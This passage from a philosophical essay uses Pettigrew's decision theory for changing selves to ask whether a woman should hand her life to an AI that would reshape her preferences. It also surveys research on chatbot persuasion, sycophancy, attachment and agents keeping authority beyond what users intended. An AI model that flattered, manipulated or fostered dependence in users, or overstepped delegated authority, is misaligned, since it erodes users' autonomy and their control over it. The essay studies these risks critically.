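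Nadia only has to judge whether two differences in strength of desire are equal, not how strong any desire is in absolute terms. Pettigrew considers this a reasonable thing to ask. Briggs's alternative, based on prudence, gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those they would have had, without favouring present ones. In Nadia's case, though, her choice determines which preferences become actual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, whether either approach succeeds is an open question.

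### When the AI has shaped the judge

Matching intervals requires someone who knows both what Nadia wants when she decides and what she wants later. The obvious person is her later self, who doesn't exist yet, so Nadia has to predict what that self would say. This may work when someone is choosing a career. But if Nadia delegates, the AI will have spent ten years influencing the self who makes the comparison.

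Whether she should delegate depends on the size of the change she reports. If her liking for the delegated life rises by r, delegating scores 2 + rw, so she should delegate only if w is above 4/r. A rise of 16 gives the usual threshold of 1/4, and a rise of 8 gives 1/2. With a rise of 4 or less, delegating never scores higher than not delegating. The AI might make her want the delegated life more but also leave her mistaken about how much more.

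This can happen if she forgets how much she used to care. Suppose her liking for the delegated life has risen by only 8, and she remembers her friends as half as important to her as they were. She will say that the rise equals what her friends were worth. Her present self knows they were worth 16, so if she relied on that answer she would put the shaped self's utility at 18 when it is really 10. With a later-self weight of 0.4, delegating would seem to score 8.4 and beat 6, but its true score is 5.2. Predicting the later self's answer correctly wouldn't help Nadia, because the answer itself would be wrong.

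This can happen without the AI tampering with her memory. Crockett (2026), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, lists as an open question whether people who go through transformative experiences also lose the ability to tell what things were like for them before. Present feelings can also distort memory. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that, a week after the vote, Harris voters remembered having been more optimistic than they really were, while Trump voters remembered having been more pessimistic. It suggests that these false memories helped to explain how the voters felt by then. The voters were remembering predictions rather than wants, and only a short time had passed. But if a delighted Nadia made the same kind of mistake as the Trump voters, she would remember disliking the delegated life more than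 she did, and would overstate the rise.

She might not notice the AI's part in any of this. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people who wrote with an AI assistant, participants felt firmly in control of their writing, but what they wrote changed substantially, and some said their stance had changed too. One recalled that a suggestion had shifted their attention from an idea's advantages to its disadvantages. Another denied being influenced at all.

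Before the handover, Nadia could protect herself by recording which lives she prefers, which gambles she would accept and what she would give up for her friends. Her later self could check her memories against the record, which would make it easy to refute a claim that she had never cared much about her friends. The record would have to be kept where the AI couldn't alter it, since people are poor at noticing changes to their own answers. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick paper survey that reversed some of the moral opinions people had just given. Most reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two. Many went on to argue for the opposite of their original answers. They had answered only moments earlier, while Nadia would be reading her answers ten years later.

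Even an untouched record couldn't show how strong Nadia's feelings were. It could show that her friends mattered to her four times as much as the difference between the two lives, but the 16 and the 4 are on a scale that only her present self can connect with a feeling. Her later self would still have to judge how the recorded difference compares with the change in her, and that judgement would still be in doubt.

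People who know Nadia could help compare the strength of her past and present desires, because strong desires show in behaviour. A friend who saw her give up a promotion for her independence has some evidence of how much she valued independence, and could watch what she now gives up to keep the AI. But the friend would be comparing the two Nadias from outside, which raises the same problem as comparing different people. If the AI had also made her bolder, she would take larger risks for everything and might seem to want everything more.

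The AI could affect this evidence as well. It manages Nadia's social calendar, so it would influence which friends still saw her, and it might write many of her messages to the rest. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about political questions with and without AI help, and asked 11,091 others to judge the writers from the texts. The writers seemed more opinionated and more positive when they had AI help. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted versions. Friends who knew Nadia mainly through such messages might therefore think she was more delighted than she was.

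She could also ask people who have already delegated, but the same doubts apply to their memories. Randell adds that someone who relies on testimony about a transformative choice may overlook the risks that would drive their own change, and so prepare badly for it.

How much these checks help depends on the later self's weight. If the weight is 0.1, the rise has to be above 40, or two and a half times what Nadia's friends are worth to her now. Old records and candid friends might well rule out a rise that large. If the weight is 0.5, the rise only has to be above 8, and probably no one could tell a rise of 7 from a rise of 9.

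## Setting weights by connection to the present self

Pettigrew does not think rationality determines how much weight Nadia should give her later self. He rejects nearly all of the several proposed requirements he examines, and he describes the few limits he accepts as closer to moral requirements than rational ones. Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that a person's values are not open to rational criticism, and Pettigrew takes much the same view of how a person balances the values of their different selves.

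He does think philosophy can give people things to consider when they set their weights. These all come from the work of Derek Parfit, who thought that being the same person over time consists in other facts, such as the psychological links between earlier and later selves. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), Parfit argued that this view makes the traditional conception of prudence indefensible. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit describes the demand that we give equal weight to all parts of our future when looking after ourselves, which many people accept even if they reject self-interest as a guide to life. But if the links are what matter, and they weaken over time, a person can reasonably care less about their distant future.

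Parfit calls the strength of these links connectedness, meaning how much two selves share memories, beliefs, intentions and values. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, explains it by counting direct connections. If someone sees a red car in the morning and remembers it that afternoon, the memory is one connection between the morning self and the afternoon self. A belief or character trait that lasts until the afternoon is another, and so is a plan that the person makes in the morning and carries out later. Parfit distinguishes connectedness from continuity, which holds between two selves whenever a chain of strongly connected selves links them. Continuity has no degrees, so Nadia is fully continuous with whoever she will be in ten years, however few direct connections remain.

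Pettigrew suggests giving a self more weight the more strongly it is connected to the present self. He discusses connections through past sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, and shared values.

### What the present self owes to past selves

Blandine, one of Pettigrew's characters, spent years wanting to be a musician because she valued the emotional side of life most. Two weeks ago her values reversed, and she now wants to study particle physics. Friends ask her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone choosing for themselves to be guided partly by what they wanted ten years earlier. As a rule about weights, this means every past self should get a weight of 0.

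Pettigrew needs only one exception to refute such a general rule. He considers Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew doesn't think this refutes Brandt, because Bill's values probably haven't changed. Bill is tempted, which for Pettigrew means that something has interfered with how a person's values usually lead to their actions. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day, and is then fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Few people would object if Brenda called a priest, because her values really have changed. Nadia's later self is like Brenda in this respect, since by stipulation she really does love the delegated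 life.

Pettigrew bases his own exception on two examples. Roshni's late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni, and had earlier worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school. Roshni is undecided about university and knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for her to let that wish decide the matter. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices. They stayed in to practise and study while their friends went out, and without their work she would have no university place. Pettigrew concludes that Blandine may give their values some weight. He goes further in his Beneficiary Principle, which says that a self that has justly benefited from its past selves' sacrifices is obliged to give their preferences some weight.

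The obligation is stronger if the later self sought the benefit or could have given it up, and the minimum weight rises with the size of the sacrifice. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles, arguing that people can't throw books into a stranger's house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also wants to exclude moral blackmail, where Nat does favours for Neil to put Neil in his debt. Pettigrew considers this an investment, not a sacrifice, because a cost is a sacrifice only if the person expects no repayment and would not receive any even if their plan succeeded.

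This definition makes it doubtful that Blandine owes her past selves anything. If they practised to become a musician, they were investing in a career they wanted. Pettigrew can derive an obligation only by supposing that they worked so that she would be free to choose later. The past selves who cared most about the music would then have the weakest claim. Other philosophers would give abandoned values no weight. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, reports that on Bykvist's "harmony view" a past preference counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. She reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that someone who has changed their core principles would be acting inauthentically if they continued their earlier self's plans.

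Even if Pettigrew is right about the past, that does not settle Nadia's decision. Suppose an earlier Nadia worked long hours to build up the savings she now lives on, and also valued the delegated life at 2 and the self-run life at 6. If that earlier self gets a weight of 0.3 and the present and later selves split the rest equally, the later self gets 0.35. That is still above the threshold of 1/4, so Nadia should delegate.

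### Shared memories and beliefs

People generally prefer good things sooner and bad things later, which economists call discounting the future. Pettigrew points out that caution, since a person may not live to enjoy a later benefit, explains only a small part of this. Suppose someone enjoys every block of chocolate equally and would rather have one today than two in a week. To justify this by caution alone, they would have to think they had about an even chance of dying within the week.

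Parfit's explanation is that the self who would eat the later chocolate shares fewer memories, beliefs, hopes and fears with the self who is choosing. Pettigrew finds that this matches his own feelings about his distant future, and he uses it to set weights. If Nadia shares less with her self in ten years than with her self next month, she can reasonably give the later self less weight.

Ahmed objects that anyone who discounts in this way can be led into trades that leave them worse off. He weights each future self's well-being by its connectedness to the present self. Suppose half of a person's present mental states will have a direct connection to the self of one year from now, and a tenth to the self of five years from now. A unit of well-being in five years is then worth 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, of a unit in one year. But connections fade at different speeds. Suppose half of them are everyday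 memories, half of which disappear each week, and the other half are character traits that never change. Connectedness falls from 1 to 0.75 after one week and to 0.625 after two. The first week's delay reduces it by a quarter, but the second reduces what is left by only a sixth. The person is therefore more impatient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later.

A deliberately extreme example shows how this can reduce someone's well-being. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she counts a unit on Thursday as worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but by Tuesday she counts it as worth only 0.2.

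| Day | Trade that Alice accepts | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 60 | 60 |
| Monday | 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| Tuesday | 40 units on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

Alice agrees to both trades and ends up worse off on both days. Ahmed adds that foreseeing the offers wouldn't help her. If she refused on Monday, she would still accept on Tuesday and end up with 70 and 20. By Monday's standards that is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, while 50 and 50 is worth 90, so on Monday she would rather make the first trade. She could avoid the loss by discounting at a constant rate, but connectedness does not fall at a constant rate.

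The argument assumes that Alice is equally patient at all times, which economists call stationarity. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires this. Alice may be more strongly connected to her next-day self on the day her child is born than on an ordinary Friday, because she will remember more of that day. But he accepts that some people's days are alike enough for the argument to apply, so he has to argue that a person can be exploitable without being irrational.

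He points out that anyone whose preferences change is exploitable. Suppose that in the morning someone prefers a ticket for *Hamilton*, and in the afternoon they prefer a ticket for *In the Heights*. They might pay a little for the first and then pay again to swap it for the second, which they could have had for nothing. If this made them irrational, every change of preference would be irrational. The aggregate utility rule produces such changes for anyone who always gives their current self the most weight. Aneri, for example, would choose a future with more autonomy at work when she starts her police training, and one with less after the training has changed her.

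Pettigrew compares this with an argument about credences. People whose credences break the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. He thinks this alone isn't enough to condemn the credences, since the person may never meet those bets. The stronger reason is a mathematical result that some other credences would do better on average over all the bets the person might face, whatever the world is like. He sees no way to prove anything similar about changing preferences, because the proof needs a fixed set of utilities for judging the results, and the morning self and the afternoon self have different ones.

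His reply succeeds as a defence of people whose weights change, but it doesn't remove the loss. Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday would both rather have 60 and 60 than 50 and 50, so she has a reason to bind herself in advance if she can. Nadia would also be more exposed to such losses than most people, because the AI would control her money and many of the offers that reached her. She couldn't assume that she was unlikely to face a sequence of choices that would leave her worse off. The wider debate is unsettled too. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

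### Equal weights and alienation

If a self's weight never changed during a person's life, passing time could not make them switch preferences in this way. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix the weights would be to make them all equal. He denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate the present self from its own decisions. A person may share few memories, beliefs and values with the self they will be in fifty years, so a requirement to count that self as much as their present one would seem imposed from outside. Peter Railton made the same complaint about utilitarian morality, which people can experience as "an alien set of demands".

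In ethics, the obvious reply to the worry about alienation is that morality is supposed to take people beyond their own point of view. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti because that life fits his real concerns, and many readers think this Gauguin is merely self-indulgent. Pettigrew doesn't think the reply works for decision theory, since it isn't immoral to want a theory of choice to respect the chooser's point of view. He stops short of calling equal weights irrational, so someone who doesn't mind the alienation can use them.

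Viganò gives future selves a stronger claim. She argues that when a self exists makes no difference to its moral worth, and that the present self has more power only because it comes first. The present self is therefore obliged to protect whatever a later self would need to live by its own principles, such as health, education, income and the freedom to think critically. A young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education, in case her later self wants a different life. The obligation is the same however much the two selves' values differ. For Nadia, it would mean making sure that in ten years she could still judge the arrangement and end it.

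Pettigrew uses a similar idea when he defends the Beneficiary Principle. If a kidnapper forced a group of people to take turns deciding for everyone, whoever had the power on a given day should consider what the others wanted. Nadia has that power now and her later self does not, which is a reason to give the later self some weight even if the two share very little, but it doesn't determine how much.

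### How a later self can outweigh any fixed weight

Past sacrifices and shared memories can affect the weights, but neither consideration takes account of who or what changed the later self. After ten years of delegation, Nadia may still remember her childhood, her friends and the day she signed up, and most of her factual beliefs may be the same. If the weight depended on these connections, it would be the same whether the AI, a new job or a child had changed her values. (The AI's choice of news would alter some of her beliefs, but so would ten years of reading anyone else's.)

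The weight also wouldn't depend on how strongly the later self wants the delegated life, so a strong enough preference could make up for a low weight, as in Aneri's case. Pettigrew doesn't apply his rule to an AI, but it can be applied to Nadia's case. Let k be the utility that Nadia's shaped self gives the delegated life, and let w be that self's weight. Delegating is better whenever k is greater than 2 + 4/w, which is 42 at a weight of 0.1 and 402 at a weight of 0.01. A lower weight means k has to be higher, but an AI that could keep raising k would eventually make delegating the better option at any weight above 0, whether or not anyone intended it to raise k.

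One possible defence is that human desires have a maximum strength. If nobody could value anything at more than 100 on Nadia's scale, a weight of 0.04 would be low enough, because k would then have to be above 102. But Nadia would have to use that weight for every later self with the same connections to her, including one who had come to love a new job or a child. If she avoids manipulation by keeping the weight very low, she also ignores almost everything else her future selves might want.

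### Closeness of values

Pettigrew introduces closeness of values through another problem with equal weights, which he calls the Stoic objection. People often come to value the situation they are in. Studies of police recruits, for example, suggest both that people with certain values choose the police and that training changes their values. A person can therefore choose some of their future values by choosing a situation. With equal weights, they should often choose whichever situation they would come to like most.

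Suppose someone lives under an oppressive regime, and their past and present selves value life there at 2. By campaigning, they could bring about a freer society, which all their selves would value at 6. Or they could give in, leaving the regime alone and learning to love it, so that their later self valued life there at k. With equal weights for the three selves, campaigning scores 6 and giving in scores (2 + 2 + k)/3, which is higher if k is above 14. At Nadia's figure of 18, giving in scores about 7.3, so under equal weights the person should give in even though they could have improved the society.

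Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable. The problem arises even when no self has morally impermissible values, so giving no weight to selves with such values would not fully solve it. For example, we say that people have sold out when they drop their commitments to fit a comfortable job, and we tend to disapprove more the further their values have moved. He therefore suggests that, other things being equal, a self should have more weight the closer its utilities are to the present self's.

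Only utilities that bear on the decision should count towards this distance. Two people's disagreement about whether George Eliot would make a good prime minister in the 2020s is irrelevant to choosing a career. Pettigrew counts utilities for outcomes that the present self thinks could happen, given the available options. He suggests measuring the distance between the two sets of utilities with the straight-line distance used in his argument for averaging, or a related measure.

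Pettigrew also uses Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman to support the view that shared values are part of connectedness. Pyotr, a young socialist who will inherit a large estate, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he has become bourgeois and asks. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, but Parfit thinks Anna should refuse because, in an ethically important sense, the man asking is not the man she made the promise to. Pyotr may still remember his youth, and the main thing he has lost is the values he held then.

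Pyotr's story is weaker evidence than it looks, because his young values also seem better than his later ones. Suppose a selfish young count made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, then became generous and asked her to release him. His two selves could be as far apart as Pyotr's, but far fewer people would think she had to refuse. If people's verdicts change when the values are swapped, they may be responding to which values are better, not to how far apart the two selves are. Fernanda's case in the *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* raises the same doubt about pensions.

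Pettigrew's best argument for setting weights by closeness of values is the case of Fernando, who wants to commit money to charity but will prefer to spend it on portraits when he retires. If his retired self had less weight only because the two selves shared few memories, that weight would stay the same however much the retired self wanted the money. A strong enough wish would then prevail, which Pettigrew thinks is wrong. If the weight depends on closeness of values, it falls as the retired self's wishes become more extreme. Pettigrew says this fall offsets the greater strength of the wishes, so Fernando still commits the money.

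### How fast the weight has to fall

Pettigrew gives no formula connecting weight to distance, and whether the effects balance depends on that formula. We can test his claim on Nadia's case, using figures that are not his. Let d be the value distance between Nadia's present self and her shaped self, measured only by the utility each gives the delegated life. Then d = k − 2, and delegating scores 2 + w × d. Not delegating still scores 6, so delegating is better only if w × d is more than 4. As the shaped self's liking for that life grows, d rises and w falls, so the result depends on which changes faster.

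If the later self's weight, w, is 1/(2 + d), the two selves have equal weight when they agree, and w falls as they move apart. Then w × d is d/(2 + d), which is always less than 1, so delegating can never score more than 3, however much the shaped self loves it. If w is instead 1/(1 + √d), it also falls as d rises, but more slowly, and delegating is better once d is above about 23.

| Utility of delegated life to shaped self (k) | Distance (d) | Score at a fixed weight of 0.1 | Score at weight 1/(1 + √d) | Score at weight 1/(2 + d) |
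|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 18 | 16 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 25 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 102 | 100 | 12 | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 402 | 400 | 42 | 21.0 | 3.0 |

At Nadia's original figure of 18, she should not delegate under either formula. But under the square-root formula, she should delegate if the AI can increase her liking by half as much again, even though her later self's weight has by then fallen to 1/6. Pettigrew's claim therefore holds only if the weight eventually falls at least as fast as 1/d. If it falls more slowly, w × d keeps growing and a sufficiently extreme later self will always prevail.

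A weight that falls at that rate still isn't enough to protect Nadia. With a weight of w = 10/(20 + d), the later self again starts with equal weight, and the weight eventually falls in proportion to 1/d. But w × d can approach 10, so delegating can score almost 12. Delegating scores higher than not delegating once d is above about 13, and Nadia's d is 16. To protect her, the formula has to keep w × d at or below 4, the amount by which her present self prefers the self-run life.

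Another difficulty is that the unit of the shared scale can affect which option is best. Ordinarily, dividing all of both selves' utilities by 10 makes no difference, but it can when the weight depends on distance. After the division, Nadia's numbers are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.8, the distance is 1.6, and the formula 1/(2 + d) gives the later self a weight of about 0.28. Delegating then scores about 0.64 and not delegating scores 0.6, so Nadia should now delegate, even though her selves want exactly what they wanted before.

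To avoid this, Nadia would have to measure the distance against something in her own values. The obvious choice is the present self's gap of 4 between the two lives, which would make the weight 1/(2 + d/4). The verdict then no longer depends on the unit, but w × d is always less than 4, so the later self can never change the present self's decision, whatever the numbers.

### What closeness costs

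Weighting by closeness also gives less weight to later selves who have changed for good reasons. Suppose that instead of delegating, Nadia is considering training as a nurse. She now rates a nurse's life 2 and her present life 6, but she knows the work would change her so that she would come to rate it 18. The distance is 16, as before, so the formula 1/(2 + d) gives nursing the same score of about 2.9, and she should turn it down. By the same reasoning, someone who would come to love being a parent should not adopt if they now prefer their friends and the evening club by more than 1. Only a weight that depended on how the change came about could treat the nurse and the shaped self differently.

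If w × d can never be more than 1, neither manipulation nor a real improvement in how much Nadia values her life can add more than 1 to an option's score. A higher limit would allow more of both. A strict closeness formula therefore comes near to the tyranny of the current self that Pettigrew wanted to avoid. He could reply that closeness is only one consideration, and that others may justify giving the nurse more weight. But he would then need a consideration that favours her without also favouring the shaped self, and past sacrifices and shared memories don't do that.

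If weights depend on closeness, the present self's dislike of changing may also be counted twice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises a doubt like Moss's, about whether a person's weights for other selves can be cleanly separated from their current utilities. In its example, Bob might become a happy conspiracy theorist, and the paper suggests that his present utilities already reflect how much he wants that future self's happiness to count. Similarly, Nadia may give the delegated life only 2 because she dislikes the idea of becoming someone who enjoys it. If she then reduces her later self's weight because their values differ greatly, the same dislike lowers the score again. Pettigrew's realist answer is again that the 2 should record only how strongly she wants that life. But her present desires about her life include desires about who she will become,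 and it's hard to see how she could leave those out.

The remaining problem is that weights can differ between states. In the earlier example of the two flats, this favoured an option that every self liked less, but the weights were arbitrary. Weighting by closeness can produce the same result for a principled reason. Suppose Nadia is choosing between two courses. Her present self gives the first 5 and the second 4. If she takes the first, her later self will give it 11. If she takes the second, her later self will give it 10 and will think the first would have been slightly better. Every self therefore prefers the first course. But the first would also leave her with a fierce contempt for the second, which would move her values much further from her present ones. Suppose her later self therefore has a weight of 0.1 after the first course and 0.5 after the second, with the rest going to her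 present self. The first course then scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6 and the second scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so by this weighting she should take the second, even though all her selves like it less.

The contempt is for a course she would not have taken, and Pettigrew's average leaves out what a self thinks of lives it doesn't lead. His measure of distance includes those opinions, because it covers every outcome the present self thinks possible. Nadia could avoid this by measuring distance only by the outcome that actually happens. The distance would then be 6 for either course, so the weights would be equal and the first course would rank higher.

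That works if the weight is 1/(2 + d), but not if it falls faster than 1/d. With a weight of 1/(2 + d²), a shaped self who rates the delegated life 3 would bring its score to about 2.3, while one who rates it 18 would bring it to about 2.1. The score is lower even though the present self's opinion is the same and the later self likes the life far more. That might be welcome in the case of Fernando's portraits. But if a nurse came to love her work more each year, every increase in her enthusiasm would be a further reason for her younger self not to start.

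## How AI systems change what people want, and what has been measured

Ten years of delegation is assumed to raise Nadia's liking for the delegated life from 2 to 18. Most of the evidence on whether an AI could change someone that much comes from people who talked to a chatbot for between ten minutes and four weeks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied delegation itself, but its participants only imagined handing everyday tasks to an AI. It recommends following users over time to see whether they keep the same limits on an AI's authority after experiencing its successes and failures.

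An AI can change what someone says they want without giving them new values. If Nadia became convinced that the AI invests better than she does, she would rate the delegated life higher because of a new belief. A conversation could also give her a preference that passes within the hour, or she could get into the habit of asking the AI without wanting anything new. A lasting value is a goal, such as independence or achievement, that guides a person's choices across many situations for years. The example works only if Nadia's lasting values change, since a new belief or a passing mood wouldn't make her a different self in Pettigrew's sense.

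Such changes can also start in different ways. Someone may instruct a system to persuade people. If a developer trains a system on users' approval, it may learn to flatter them because flattery earns approval. Or people may change just from using a system, although nobody intended this and no training rewarded it.

### Argument and persuasion

The largest experiments are on deliberate persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models instructed to argue for positions on ten UK policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with the AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the control group, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 14 points and elite competitive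 debaters raised it by about 8. Of the people who opposed a position before talking to the AI, 48% supported it afterwards. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that the conversations mainly changed people's beliefs about the policies, and that their values may have stayed the same.

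Two smaller experiments measured something closer to values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then talked with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to make harsh ratings more lenient and lenient ratings harsher. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 150 American adults discuss someone else's dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help people think without recommending anything. Another 50 read a fixed AI-written text instead. All 200 then filled in a standard values questionnaire, which measures how much a person prioritizes personal goals, such as achievement, over social ones, such as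 tradition and care for others.

| What the researchers measured | Change soon after the conversation | Change later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy (0 to 100) | Up 12.9 points | Up 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donation from a £1 bonus | Up 21 pence | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Immorality of an act that the person first rated low (9-point scale) | Up 1.3 points | Up 1.5 points after two weeks |
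| Immorality of an act that the person first rated high (9-point scale) | Down 0.5 points | Down 0.7 points after two weeks |
| Priority of personal over social goals (6-point scale) | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points | About 0 by the next task |

The effect that Teng and colleagues found appears to last the longest, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Only 47 people came back after two weeks, and only 26 had given any ratings low enough for the chatbot to push up. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The control acts wouldn't reveal this drift because their average rating, 5.4, was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out drift as the explanation. Even so, they measured judgements of particular acts, and participants' views on how severely to punish those acts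 did not reliably change in the same way.

The questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used measures values more directly, and it detected an effect of mere exposure. But the effect was gone by the time participants had read one more dilemma and written advice about it. Rahman and colleagues interpret the effect as a change in which values were active during a judgement, and note that a person's overall ordering of values usually takes years to change. They also mention, however, earlier research without AI in which a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values still had detectable effects on reported values four weeks later.

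Persuasion can also be a by-product of training on approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers higher. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. The 2025 experiments measured beliefs and intentions straight after the exchange, so they can't show how long people stayed convinced.

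### Selection of what people see and can choose

Nadia's AI would choose her news, her engagements and some of her work, so it could change what she does without arguing for anything. Recommender systems, which pick the films or posts that users see, work in a similar way. Much of the earlier research on whether these systems change people's tastes used simulated users, so it could only show what would happen if tastes changed in some assumed way.

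*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, and fewer from the others. This kind of experiment can show how much recommendations affect what people watch while the recommendations are in place. To show a change in taste, the researchers would also have to restore the usual recommendations and check whether people kept choosing the category they had seen more of.

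A lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to improve its content. Users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. According to the paper, this was because the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. The users may have wanted the same things throughout, and nobody had planned for the campaign to make the platform more engaging. Similarly, if Nadia saw less of her friends after ten years, she might care less about them, or the AI might have stopped arranging for her to see them.

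Better evidence that selection can change lasting values comes from research that doesn't involve AI. The studies of police recruits and migrants that Pettigrew cites suggest that people's values shift after they enter a new setting. An AI that chose Nadia's work and company would be choosing her setting, so it could plausibly change her values in the same way. But those studies give no reason to think the change would make her love delegation.

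### Habit and reliance

Researchers need to follow people for longer to detect a change of habit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI to talk to. People usually prefer to take such matters to friends and family. The flattering AI reduced this stated preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. This is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual conventions. People with the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. But the researchers found no difference in how much time they spent with others, or in how ready they were to admit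 that they might be wrong.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to keep using the flattering one. A developer who trained a model on such choices could therefore unintentionally increase people's reliance on it.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the experimental condition made no significant difference. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more, because participants were randomly assigned to conditions but chose how much to use it.

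*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe examples of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of these harms. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%, for example by sending messages that the AI wrote and then regretting it. They found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had clearly become inauthentic.

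But the method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed the way Nadia's do would be pleased with the result and report no regrets, so the researchers would have missed her. Users' ratings wouldn't have helped either, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

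People can also come to rely more on an AI without deciding to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures involving AI agents, and in 44 of its 695 cases, authority lasted longer or extended further than the user intended. These users hadn't granted new permission, but the old permission was still in force. Similarly, Nadia might discover after a few years that the AI was handling matters she had meant to keep for herself, and that she had grown used to it.

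### Attachment

People can want something more while enjoying it less, as often happens in addiction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

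In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended, measured weekly, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had the relationship-seeking versions also ended the month about 6 points keener on future AI companionship, although their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

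These effects seem to require repeated conversations. In a parallel trial where people had a single conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companions a month later. The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth but didn't instruct it to make people want more AI. Ordinary training could have a similar result, because developers often train models on preferences that people express after a short exchange, when a warm chatbot is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found stronger relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones.

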